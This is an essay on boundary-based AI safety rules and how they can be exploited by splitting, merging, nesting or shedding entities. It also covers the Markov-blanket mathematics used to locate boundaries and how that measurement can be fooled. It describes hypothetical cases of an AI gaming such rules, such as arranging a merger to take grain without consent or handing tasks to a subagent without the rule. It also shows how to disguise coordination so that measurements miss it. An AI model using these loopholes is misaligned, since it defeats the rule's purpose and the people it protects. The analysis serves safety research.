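# Creating, splitting, merging and nesting entities to exploit AI rules that protect boundaries

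## What a boundary-based rule protects and why it matters what counts as one entity

A boundary-based constraint forbids an AI system from crossing or damaging the boundary of a protected entity without permission. An entity is whatever counts as one unit under the rule, such as a person, a company, a state or perhaps another AI agent. Its boundary separates it from the rest of the world. Examples are a person's skin, the firewall around a computer network and a national border. Since 2022 a small group of AI safety researchers has worked on such rules as a minimum standard of conduct for very capable AI systems. They hope such a rule could keep people safe even if nobody has managed to teach the systems human values.

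People and AIs can exploit a boundary-based rule by changing which entities exist. If someone splits a company in two, merges it with another, or moves its property into a new firm, conduct that used to break the rule can now comply with it, even though the wording hasn't changed. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from law, economics and computer science, because people have been restructuring to get around human rules for far longer than AI systems have had rules.

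### Why protect boundaries and not preferences

Much of the idea comes from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. His *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) describes a boundary as some kind of layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, with examples ranging from cell membranes to the fence around a family's yard. A boundary should mark a division that really exists, rather than just any social norm, and norms are a way to protect that division. For example, in a culture with a norm against touching people uninvited, Alex has to ask before hugging his boss.

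Critch originally used boundaries in bargaining theory. In standard models, each side has a fixed fallback, the outcome it gets if talks fail. In practice, the other side can attack a fallback during the talks, so it stays fixed only if something protects it. For many people, that protection is a home they can walk away to. A boundary therefore helps establish what each party has before anyone considers their preferences.

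Later that year, Critch (2022) proposed in *«Boundaries», Part 3b* that boundaries be treated as more fundamental than preferences. An observer can only infer preferences from behaviour, but he argues that boundaries are often visible from outside because one can measure how much information passes between two parts of the world. He gives a mathematical definition along these lines. If he is right, an AI could avoid harming a stranger without knowing what the stranger wants. The blog post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* gives the example of a bacterium, where respecting it would probably mean leaving its membrane intact, without considering its wishes.

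David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, included the idea in a plan for building safe AI, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022). He proposed that AI services help people write a model of the world that people can understand. People would state their safety requirements in terms of that model and deploy an AI only after a checking algorithm had established that it meets them. The plan needs a list of requirements that is much shorter than "everything humans value" but still makes human survival very likely. Davidad called the claim that such a list exists the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, and said he was optimistic about it largely because of Critch and Scott Garrabrant's work on boundaries. In a January 2023 comment, reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he named defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings as his favourite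 target, "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values.

Such a modest rule leaves some serious harms uncovered. According to an explanation of the plan in the same compilation, the rule would work against violence and pandemics but probably not against cancer, which grows inside the patient's own boundary. Davidad, answering test cases under the *Agent membranes* post, said that destroying all of someone's food sources would almost surely not pierce that person's boundary. An AI would therefore need separate goals for food, clean water and breathable air. One commenter on the compilation gave an extreme example, in which an AI could run the whole economy until people were unable to manage without it and then stop, letting everyone die without crossing anyone's boundary.

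Davidad has since moved on from his plan, which grew into a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. His *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) still called for specifications about what happens in the world, for instance that some formally defined harm will very probably not occur. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and her May 2026 restatement of it, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, centres on tools for verifying software and infrastructure, with cybersecurity first. Davidad's original architecture assumed that the world would coordinate on safe use of AI, but *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, reports that he no longer expects this. He has also come to think that frontier models have largely grasped what it means to be good, which weakens the case for a stopgap that avoids the question. Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in a January 2026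 *Dialogue*, thinks that neither humans nor language models have discovered what it means to be good.

The boundary-based constraint remains a proposal, and its best-known advocate has partly lost interest in it. But even if nobody adopts his plan, the problem of deciding what counts as one entity arises whenever someone gives an AI an instruction containing a word like "organisation", "customer" or "user".

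### Finding the entities comes first

In a 2024 dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the interviewer described the job as locating the important boundaries in the world and then somehow protecting them. Davidad agreed. "Somehow protecting" contains a decision about how much protection each entity gets, so it is clearer to count three steps:

1. Find the entities.
2. Assign each one its protection. The formula for this, given an entity's size or resources, is the protection function.
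3. Forbid crossings without permission.

Most of the published argument is about the last step. Readers of the *Agent membranes* post asked whether it counts as piercing someone's membrane to distract them by talking, or to encase their house in concrete while they are inside. One suspected that any precise definition would either leave easy ways to torture or destroy the protected agent, or else forbid so much that nobody could live with it. (Another replied that this was an assertion without an argument, which seems fair.)

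These are good questions, but they assume we already know who the protected parties are. If the AI has the wrong list, it will protect the wrong things even if it does the other two steps perfectly. The list describes the world at the moment the AI looks, so anyone with a reason to change the list can try to change the world first. A different commenter came close to this point with a story about Steve. An enemy who knows Steve well creates new minds that Steve would care about, hurts them, and never tells him. Steve's own membrane stays intact, so whether the enemy has broken the rule depends entirely on whether the new minds are on the list.

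How much this matters depends on which entities the rule is meant to protect. The interviewer suggested to davidad that he meant the boundaries of moral patients (beings whose interests count morally), namely humans, to some degree plants and animals, and "maybe nations, institutions, and other things". Davidad agreed, to first order. His ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. For the last of these, he imagined using boundaries to identify the humans in a world and then defining a cooperative game with them as the players, though he said he hadn't thought much about it. If the boundaries misidentified the humans, the game would have the wrong players.

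The list of protected humans is fairly hard to tamper with, because nobody can divide a person in two to get a second share of protection. But one reader of the dialogue commented that institutions sometimes have no single intuitive boundary, so someone has to choose among several candidates. The reader's examples were property rights and the sovereignty of communities or municipalities, where culture, law and custom set the starting point and results vary greatly from place to place. The reader saw an advantage in this, because developers could build systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects, which would make deployment easier.

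That is probably right, but people can redraw a boundary that people chose. A legislature can do it, and a company's owners can often redraw the company's boundary with some paperwork. Critch lists national borders among real boundaries, and he points out that wars between states are largely about where the new borders will go.

The human cases at the core of the list aren't perfectly clear-cut either. The same reader asked when a fetus gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia always violates one. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (January 2026), Vals and davidad discussed which principles independent minds would converge on. Davidad doubted that "one human, one vote" would be among them, because of "the difficulty of identifying individuals in general". He called the idea of non-overlapping individuals an important approximation.

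### Four ways to change the list

Suppose a food distributor puts an AI in charge of its supplies and gives it one firm rule: never take resources from any organisation without that organisation's consent. A bakers' co-operative nearby has forty members and a full grain store. The rule is similar to one of Critch's examples, as he lists moving money from one company into another without permission as a typical violation. But Critch wants the permission of "the relevant stakeholders", while the distributor's rule requires only the organisation's consent. The rule's protection function is flat, meaning that every organisation, whatever its size, has one complete veto.

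*Splitting* means dividing one entity into several that count separately under the rule. Suppose the co-op turns its grain store, ovens and vans into three companies. A deal that involves all three now needs three consents, so the same forty bakers have three vetoes instead of one. But splitting can also leave them worse off. If the new grain company has a single director, the AI has to persuade only that director instead of a members' meeting.

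*Merging* means joining several entities into one that counts once. Nineteen of the bakers lose a vote on whether the co-op should merge with the distributor, and the merger goes ahead. Grain now moves between departments of the same firm, so the AI has taken nothing from any organisation, and the nineteen bakers no longer have a veto.

*Nesting* means placing an entity or asset inside another entity, so that the outer boundary governs it. The rule doesn't cover a van that one baker owns privately, because she isn't an organisation, but it does once she transfers the van to the co-op. Nesting can also remove protection. If the co-op becomes a subsidiary of a holding company, it keeps its name and members, but an AI that treats the whole group as one organisation will ask the holding company for consent instead of the bakers.

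*Shedding* means restructuring so that a duty, penalty or limit no longer applies to the assets or activity it was meant for. Suppose the AI does take grain wrongfully, and the distributor has a duty to return it. The distributor moves the grain into a new company with no obligations, so the distributor still has the duty but no longer has any grain. An AI might shed the rule itself by handing the purchasing to a subagent (an agent that another agent creates or directs) and leaving the rule out of the subagent's instructions.

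Two of these terms can apply to the same manoeuvre, because splitting, merging and nesting describe what happens to the structure, while shedding describes what happens to an obligation. The distributor in the last example, for instance, sheds its duty through a split.

### Who gains, and who does the restructuring

A restructuring can serve three aims. It can gain protection, as when the co-op becomes three companies. It can remove a duty, as it does for the distributor with the wrongfully taken grain. It can also strip protection from something the rule used to cover, as when someone steers the grain into the company with one pliable director.

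It also matters whether the protected party, a third party such as a rival or a creditor, or the AI itself does the restructuring. Forbidding the AI to create, merge or dissolve organisations addresses only the restructuring it does itself. If a rival buys the co-op's holding company and consents to everything, the AI can collect the grain without restructuring anything.

Motives are also harder to judge than the example suggests. The bakers may want separate companies so that a fire in the ovens doesn't bankrupt the grain store, and a rule that ignored every new company would penalise them for a sensible precaution. Setting up the same companies would look much more suspicious if the AI arranged it the day before it took the grain.

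Historical evidence is mostly about people dealing with other people's rules. The incentive to exploit loopholes should carry over to AI systems, since a loophole is worth the same whoever uses it. Each new company takes fees and attention to set up, which limits how many companies people create, but these requirements might be much less of a limit for software that can fill in the forms.

### Satisfying the letter of the rule

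When an AI arranges the merger to get at the grain, it is engaging in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a rule or objective while defeating its purpose. A simple example is an AI writing code that passes the tests but doesn't otherwise work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview about his programme, davidad said that formal proofs are much harder to game than tests because a proof has to cover every case.

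A proof covers every case of a statement, but only as that statement was written. If "organisation" in the statement means an entry on the company register, the proof establishes only that no registered company lost anything without consent. An AI that had a co-op struck off the register before taking something from it without consent would still satisfy the statement. A commenter on davidad's architecture said that anything able to find a plan satisfying the safety theorem "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". To catch hidden harms, the architecture tests each policy against a wide set of possible world-models, in the hope that at least one will expose the trick. That helps when the danger lies in a mistake about the facts, but it's less clear how it helps when every model agrees on the facts and the definition is flawed.

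Goodhart pressure is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once actors gain from changing the measure. It can arise without a cunning AI. Before the distributor adopts its rule, the number of registered organisations in town is a passable guide to how many groups are running something together. Once every registration brings a veto, groups register more companies than they otherwise have a use for, and the number becomes a worse guide.

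How easily a rule can be exploited in these ways depends partly on how it identifies an entity. A formal criterion is based on legal or recorded status, such as registration, while a functional criterion is based on how the entity works, such as who controls it or how information flows through it. After the co-op splits, it is three organisations by the formal criterion but still one by a functional criterion based on control, since the same members' meeting still decides everything. The reader of davidad's dialogue suggested building systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects, which leads to formal criteria. Critch, writing about AI containment, recommends defining boundaries by information flow, which is a functional criterion.

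Anyone can check a register, and a company can know in advance whether it counts as a separate entity, but the entries are easy to change. Control and information flow are harder to observe, and an AI that has to estimate them can get them wrong or be fooled. They are also harder to change without giving something up. If the bakers want three separate vetoes under a test of control, they have to let somebody else run two of the companies.

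## Finding boundaries by measuring information flow, and how the measurement can be manipulated

An AI that finds boundaries by measuring information flow uses data, not the company register, to work out which parts of the world belong together. The usual tool is the Markov blanket, a statistical concept from the 1980s.

### Markov blankets

The mutual information of two variables X and Y is how much, on average, someone learns about one by observing the other:

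I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. Two fair coins that always land the same way share one bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the mutual information between X and Y once Z is known. When it is zero, Z screens X off from Y. Suppose frost ruins the wheat, the bad harvest raises the price of grain, and the high price makes a baker cut her output. If the frost affects her output only through the price, anyone who already knows the price learns nothing more about her output from hearing about the frost.

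The computer scientist Judea Pearl used the term Markov blanket for the smallest set of variables that screens one variable off from all the others in a network. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues explain in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this set contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket needs these other causes because knowing a joint effect, which statisticians call a collider, creates a link between its causes. For example, a faulty oven and a forgetful baker may be unrelated, but once someone knows that the bread burned, learning that the oven works makes it more likely that the baker forgot the bread.

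### Critch's directed version

Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), extends this from single variables to living systems. He divides the state of the whole world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the interior, which he calls the viscera.
- A, the active boundary, meaning the features of the boundary that the interior mainly controls. These are the system's actions.
- P, the passive boundary, meaning the features that the environment mainly controls. These are its perceptions.
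- E, the environment.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plainer summary of Critch's post, gives the example of shining a light at someone. The light activates the eyes and the eyes send signals to the brain, but the light doesn't act on the brain directly. Likewise, other people learn what someone thinks from words and actions, without reading the person's mind. In a perfect boundary nothing passes directly between V and E. Critch measures how far a real boundary falls short of that:

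Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

A prime marks the state one time step later, and Agg combines the values for all the time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is therefore how much the environment helps to predict a person's next inner state and action, for someone who already knows the person's present inner state, actions and perceptions. If outside influences arrive only through the senses, the environment adds nothing and infiltration is zero. Real boundaries always leak a little (viruses get in and brain waves radiate out), so Critch calls his object an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

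Critch also requires the interior and boundary together to carry out a decision-making process that keeps this arrangement going. A rule describing those decisions takes only V, A and P as inputs, so it can predict the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. This condition also gives Critch a way to treat consent. When two single-celled organisms open their boundaries to exchange DNA, neither violates the other's boundary if each cell's own decision rule led it to open. In the bakers' case, a contract that they read and sign comes in through the passive boundary and goes out through the active one, while a lorry that empties their grain store at night bypasses both.

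### Too many boundaries

The formulas apply to more than people. A cell can have low leakage, as can the person it belongs to and the firm that employs her. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) accept this in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, and argue that the mind's boundary is nested, exists at several scales and sometimes includes objects outside the body. That may be fine for a theory of mind, but a rule that gives each entity a veto must specify whether the person or the firm holds it.

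In an online discussion of these ideas, one commenter asked whether two friends who work well together form a new being whose membrane also needs protecting. The commenter thought they did, as did families, parties and companies, and suggested giving every possible membrane some weight, with individual humans getting most of it. Someone else asked why the rule couldn't just list the humans by hand. The reply was that this would leave out dogs, and perhaps any people the rule's writers forgot. Whoever set the weights would make most of the decision about who gets protection, which the measurement was supposed to settle, and a handwritten list would remove the measurement from that decision entirely.

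Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. A person using a stick can count as an agent with or without the stick. For a learning program built on a neural network, one can draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator or around only the last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as the program's best policy. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that the view is false. A developer could accept the drawback and announce in advance which level the rule protects.

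Nonliving things can also have low-leakage boundaries. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock has a fairly clear boundary that usually lasts longer than a living thing's. Critch's decision-making condition should exclude rocks, but it doesn't settle the choice between a baker and her co-op, since both make decisions that keep themselves going.

Bruineberg and colleagues make a more basic criticism, aimed mainly at the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free energy principle treats anything with a Markov blanket as if it were making inferences about the world beyond. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. The mathematics supports only the first kind. Getting the second requires added assumptions about what the world is like,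 and the philosophical conclusions then depend mostly on those assumptions. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, add that organisms and their surroundings constantly affect each other, which makes exact blankets highly unusual.

Some defenders answer that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to give a single boundary, and that the extra assumptions aren't arbitrary. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, work within Friston's framework but concede that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning" of a system in two. The criticism applies less to Critch than to Friston, because Critch asks only for approximate separation. But he hopes that boundaries have a relatively objective meaning, which is less plausible if blankets are features of models rather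 than of the systems they describe. An AI would then find different entities depending on which variables its model contains, and other people can influence which variables those are.

### Agents that move

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised a different difficulty in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, crediting the argument to Sam Eisenstat. In a model of the world whose variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of those variables. A grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees, so no fixed set of regions always contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else. A modeller could instead use a variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but they would already have found the grasshopper and wouldn't need a blanket to find it.

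John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, replied that this assumes too narrow a kind of blanket. The blanket can be any random variable that makes inside and outside independent, including one computed from the physics in a complicated way, such as "the temperature of the skin". Demski accepted this and no longer endorses his post. Wentworth then objected to his own argument, saying that one presumably has to know where the agent is to know which function of the variables is the blanket. Demski disagreed, because knowing that skin temperature belongs to the blanket doesn't tell anyone where the skin is.

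Demski still worried that Critch needs a causal model to distinguish inputs from outputs, because it's unclear how to recover causes when the boundary variables are arbitrary functions of the physics. A commenter suggested building a coarser causal model on top of the detailed one, so that an intervention in one corresponds to an intervention in the other. That seems promising, but someone would still have to choose the coarser model.

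### Attempts to find agents in data

Beck and Ramstead address the problem of movement with an algorithm that labels each small element of a system as interior, boundary or environment, and lets the labels change over time. In simple simulations, it correctly labelled the parts of a cell and of a burning fuse, whose flame travels and consumes new material.

In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Gunnar Zarncke (2025) tried to find agents in unlabelled recordings of a simulated world. His program groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a blanket, tolerating leakage up to a threshold ε. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. The program soon merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also merged agents that behaved identically. For example, it would count solar panels in different places as a single agent because they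 all respond to the sun in the same way. Zarncke says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

The choice of boundary variable can reverse the result. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die, and measured how much information their interiors shared with their immediate surroundings across about 96,000 snapshots. They shared 0.075 nats (about 0.11 bits). Conditioning on the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge raised this by 73%, when it should have lowered it if the flow were a Markov blanket. Conditioning on the concentration of chemicals at the edge lowered it by 19%. Pearson explains that the flow depends on both sides of the edge, which makes it a collider, as in the burned bread example.

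A band of surroundings about as thick as a spot's radius screened the inside from everything beyond the band. But a similar band also screened empty patches of the same size, and for those the band could be thinner. These results come from one chemical model, so the percentages won't carry over to companies or AI systems. The collider problem should still apply to them, because it follows from the mathematics of conditioning.

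Work on groups of AI agents is closer to the co-op example. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten language-model agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. When they had plain instructions or assigned personalities, the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error no better than chance. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, the guesses predicted it clearly better than chance. By this measure, changing the prompt made the agents more like a unit, even though they still couldn't communicate.

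Riedl's evidence is much stronger for the groups taken together than for any one of them. On one of his main tests, only about 3.5% of individual runs were statistically significant. But an AI deciding whether to treat a particular group as one entity has only that group's data.

None of these experiments included anyone trying to fool the measurement.

### Making one actor look like two

Suppose the bakers' grain company and oven company each accept or refuse a stream of offers. Each accepts half of them, and because one person directs both companies, their choices agree 90% of the time. For fair yes-or-no choices that agree with probability a, the shared information is

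I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

which comes to about 0.53 bits when a is 0.9. An AI that merges any two units sharing more than 0.1 bits will count these companies as one.

Suppose each company now flips its choice at random 20% of the time. If the two would have agreed, they still agree when neither flips or both do, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they would have disagreed, they agree when exactly one flips, which has probability 0.32. Agreement falls to 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.32, or about 64%, and shared information falls to about 0.06 bits. The AI now counts two entities, although the same person still directs both.

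| Chance that each company flips its choice | Agreement | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 10% | 76% | 0.20 bits |
| 20% | 64% | 0.06 bits |
| 30% | 56% | 0.01 bits |

The first column also shows how often each company makes the wrong choice. An error rate of 20% is a serious drawback if every choice matters, even if it gains the director a second veto. The director can reduce the errors by planning the flips. If only one company flips at a time, and only when the two would otherwise agree, each needs to be wrong only about 13% of the time to bring agreement down to 64%.

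The measurement is even easier to manipulate if most choices don't matter. Suppose the companies coordinate perfectly on the one choice in twenty that does, at moments the AI can't identify, and choose independently the rest of the time. They agree on only 52.5% of choices and share about 0.002 bits per choice, yet they coordinate on every important one. This is probably the method's most serious weakness, because a rule about boundaries is needed largely for rare, important acts.

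A test that compares companies in pairs can completely miss coordination among three. If two accept or refuse at random, and the third accepts when exactly one of them does and otherwise refuses, then the choices of any two companies share zero bits of information but together determine the third. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call this synergistic information, which is available only from several parts together. Analysts often measure only pairs because a full decomposition becomes intractable at about six variables. This trick guarantees that an even number of companies accept, so it helps the bakers only if they want that.

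Looking inside the companies would expose the random flipping, since the director's original instructions are still in both sets of files. Pearson notes that measuring summaries of two systems can only understate the dependence between the full systems. So if an AI watches only choices, strong dependence is good evidence of a connection, but weak dependence is poor evidence of independence. Critch's variables avoid this problem in principle because they describe everything in the world, but no real observer has that much data. Zarncke notes that nobody can look inside humans this way, though developers may have access to the internals of powerful AI systems.

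### Making two actors look like one

A manipulator can also do the reverse and add a channel. Suppose a rival wants the AI to treat the distributor and the co-op as one entity, so that moving grain between them no longer needs consent. If the AI measures only choices, the co-op would have to change its behavior a lot to make the two look like one entity. Starting from complete independence, it would have to copy the distributor's choice 80% of the time to reach 90% agreement and 0.53 bits.

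Extending the measurement to everything inside both organisations helps the AI to expose a disguised pair, but it also makes a connection easier to fake. The rival could run a small program that writes the same ten random binary digits into both sets of records every night, which would add ten bits of shared information per night without changing any decision. Critch's formula offers some protection, because information that arrives through the passive boundary doesn't count as infiltration. Emailing the ten digits to the co-op would therefore leave its boundary intact, but a program that writes them straight from the distributor's files into the co-op's would breach it, and a boundary drawn around both organisations would then leak less than the one around the co-op.

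Measuring shared information as a fraction of each unit's total information would make a few extra digits count for little in a large organisation, but companies could then use the first disguise again, and more easily. If the grain and oven companies each add nine private random digits to every recorded choice, the shared fraction falls from 53% to about 5%, and neither company has to make a wrong decision.

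Innocent causes can also make separate actors look like one. Two unrelated bakeries may buy flour on the same days because they read the same forecast. If the AI conditions on the forecast, the connection disappears, as it should. But the connection between the grain and oven companies also disappears if the AI conditions on their director's orders. Mutual information is the same whether the common cause is a forecast or a boss's orders, so someone has to decide which common causes make two actors one. Riedl and Rosas similarly say that clones can provide only redundant information, however many there are. For AI systems, an alternative is to group agents by shared goals.

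### The threshold and the observation period

With any threshold between 0.06 and 0.53 bits, the grain and oven companies count as one entity before the flipping and as two afterwards. A director who knows the threshold can add just enough noise to bring the measured information below it. With a threshold of 0.05 bits, the two companies still count as one entity after the flipping, but so do any two unrelated entities whose choices agree about 64% of the time because they read the same forecast.

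Weak dependence is easier to detect in a longer record. Riedl explains that estimates from short records tend to be too high because chance patterns look like real ones. Over ten choices, two independent companies will appear to share roughly 0.07 bits on average, slightly more than the disguised pair actually shares. After about fifty choices, 64% agreement starts to be distinguishable from chance. For the companies that coordinate on one choice in twenty, reaching the same confidence takes about 1,600 choices, and the grain may be gone before then.

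The entities may also change during a long recording. If the co-op really hands two of its companies to new owners halfway through the year, a full year's data describes neither arrangement. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) uses Markov blankets to detect when the causal structure of a system changes, and finds that the moments around a change are hard to assign correctly. Zarncke adds that an agent may change its policy in response to the attempt to discover it, perhaps only after the recording ends. Companies that know when the AI is watching can act independently until it stops.

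The result also depends on how the AI combines the values over time. Averaging over a year dilutes one day of leakage to almost nothing. Taking the maximum preserves it, but then one freak event can make the AI treat two otherwise unrelated firms as one. Critch's formulas also require a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, so someone has to decide which situations could arise. Two companies that coordinate only during a grain shortage will look independent if the distribution contains no shortages.

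Intervening avoids some of these problems. Zarncke notes that people often check whether something is an agent by prodding it to see how it reacts, and that interventions can reveal causes that passive recordings can't. The distributor's AI could make the grain company an unusual offer, chosen at random, and watch whether the oven company changes its behaviour. Because the offer is random, a shared weather forecast couldn't explain a reaction to it. The offer also arrives through the passive boundary, so making it doesn't violate the boundary. But a director who recognises the offer as a test can tell the oven company not to react.

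## When splitting or merging pays: the mathematics

However an AI identifies entities, whether anyone gains by changing the list of entities depends on the protection function P(x), where x is an entity's resources. Suppose that in a shortage the town lets the distributor's AI requisition grain without consent, but the AI must leave an organisation that has x sacks in its store at least P(x) of them.

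### Comparing one entity with two

A group that controls x + y sacks can hold them in one organisation and keep P(x + y), or hold them in two and keep P(x) + P(y). This gives a simple test:

- Splitting pays when P(x) + P(y) > P(x + y).
- Merging pays when P(x) + P(y) < P(x + y).

When P(x) = √x, the bakers' co-op keeps 10 of its 100 sacks. If it splits into two companies with 50 sacks each, they keep about 7.1 each, or 14.1 altogether. When P(x) = x²/100, for stores of up to 100 sacks, the two companies keep 25 sacks each, but they would keep all 100 if they merged.

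The difference comes from the shape of the curve. √x flattens as x grows, so small entities get more protection per sack and splitting increases the total. x²/100 steepens, so merging increases it. A flat rule, like the distributor's one veto per organisation, is an extreme case of the first kind. If a rule ignores stores below some minimum size, small organisations gain by merging until they reach it.

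For duties the inequality reverses, because the owner wants a small total. Suppose each organisation owes the town a levy of D(x) sacks. Splitting then benefits the owner when D(x) + D(y) < D(x + y). If D(x) = x²/100, the co-op owes its whole store as one organisation, but only half of it after splitting into two equal companies. A fixed fee per organisation encourages merging instead. If a rule both gives a protection and imposes a duty, and the two are measured in the same units, the test for protections applies to P − D.

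All of this assumes that protections can be added together. That is true of protected grain, since two protected stores contain more grain than one, but it is less clear for vetoes. The bakers need only one veto to block a deal, although having three may let them charge the distributor three times for agreeing.

### Only proportional protection resists both moves

If neither splitting nor merging ever increases total protection, at any size, then P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) for all positive x and y. If protection is also never negative, P must be proportional to resources, so P(x) = cx, where c = P(1). The proof has three steps.

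1. Dividing one sack among n equal entities changes nothing, so each has protection c/n. Joining m of these entities changes nothing either, so P(m/n) = cm/n. The formula therefore holds for every fraction.
2. More resources never bring less protection, because P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y), and P(y) is at least zero.
3. Some quantities, such as √2, aren't fractions. For any such x, choose a fraction q just below it and a fraction r just above it. By step 2, P(x) lies between cq and cr. As q and r close in on x, both of these approach cx, so P(x) = cx.

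The condition that protection is never negative is needed to rule out functions that add up correctly without being proportional. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) note in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* that such functions exist. These functions have no upper or lower bound on any interval, however short, so nobody would write one into a rule by accident.

A more important assumption is that P depends only on x. If P could also depend on who is inside the entity, a wider range of rules would be possible.

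### When there isn't enough to go round

P(x) describes a promise to each entity separately. But an AI may have a fixed amount of something to share out, in which case one entity's gain is another's loss. Economists have studied this since the 1980s as the bankruptcy problem. A bankrupt firm leaves an estate E, and its creditors have claims d₁, d₂ and so on, which add up to a total D that is larger than E. Three rules dominate the literature:

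- The *proportional rule* gives each creditor dᵢE/D, so everyone receives the same fraction of their claim.
- *Constrained equal awards* gives each creditor the smaller of dᵢ and λ. Everyone receives the same amount λ, except that nobody receives more than they claimed.
- *Constrained equal losses* gives each creditor dᵢ − β, or nothing if that is negative. Everyone goes short by the same amount β, except that nobody can lose more than their claim.

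In each case λ or β takes whatever value makes the awards add up to E.

Suppose the AI can leave only 100 sacks in the town, while the co-op is entitled to 60 and a rival bakery to 90. Under equal awards, each gets 50. If the co-op then divides into two companies entitled to 30 each, λ falls from 50 to 40. The two companies receive their full claims of 30 each, and the rival receives 40. The co-op's members now get 60 sacks instead of 50, and the extra ten come from the rival.

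The entitlements exceed the supply by 50 sacks. Under equal losses, each side loses 25, so the co-op gets 35. If the bakers form two companies instead, they bear two of three equal losses rather than one of two. Each company loses about 16.7 sacks, and together they get about 26.7. Two separate companies with entitlements of 30 sacks each would therefore gain by merging. Under the proportional rule, the co-op's members get 40 sacks either way.

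The rival can answer a split with one of its own. Under equal awards, suppose it divides into three companies with claims of 30. The five companies now get 20 sacks each, which gives the co-op 40 and the rival 60, the proportional division. If the co-op divides again, into four companies with claims of 15, it gets about 57. The rival can restore the 40–60 division by doubling its companies to six. As long as splitting is free, at least one side always has a reason to split again, because the AI can't pay both in full, and either side can get its full claim (60 for the co-op, 90 for the rival) by dividing it into enough small ones.

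### The theorems and what they assume

The game theorist Barry O'Neill proved the basic result in *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982). The proportional rule is the only rule that resists both splitting and merging and meets three further conditions: creditors with equal claims get equal awards, the awards vary continuously with the claims at one point or more, and adding a creditor with a claim of zero does not change anyone else's award.

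de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, showed that the three further conditions are unnecessary. Her argument leads back to the proof above. If a rule resists both moves, all the other creditors could merge into one without changing what they receive in total. A creditor's award therefore depends only on her own claim, the total of the claims and the size of the estate. With the last two fixed, the award is a function of one claim, it is never negative, and it adds up when the creditor splits. It must be proportional, and the requirement that the awards exhaust the estate fixes the constant at E/D.

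This still assumes that creditors can divide or combine their claims however they like. Ju and colleagues weakened that assumption, showing that the rule only needs to resist mergers of two entities and splits into two, provided that at least three entities could exist. So limiting the size of coalitions gives a designer no extra freedom.

A designer who needs to prevent only splitting or only merging has many more rules to choose from. De Frutos points out that a bank can divide its claim among subsidiaries, while under an income tax a married couple may be able to file jointly but neither spouse can split into two taxpayers. She gives a test for rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally, and are consistent, meaning that any subgroup that pooled its awards and applied the rule again would divide them in the same way. Under any such rule, an award depends on the creditor's own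 claim and one number shared by everyone, like λ above. With that number held fixed, merging never pays if the curve of awards against claims never steepens, and splitting never pays if it never flattens. Ju (2003), in *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems*, later characterised the rules that resist splits into two, and those that resist mergers of two, under the same three conditions.

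With the shared number λ held fixed, the curve is a protection function, and the same test applies as before. Splitting does change λ, but that change can't cancel the gain. When the co-op divides under equal awards, the old λ of 50 would give its two companies 60 sacks in total and the rival 50, which is ten too many. So λ has to fall, and in this case the rival bears the whole reduction.

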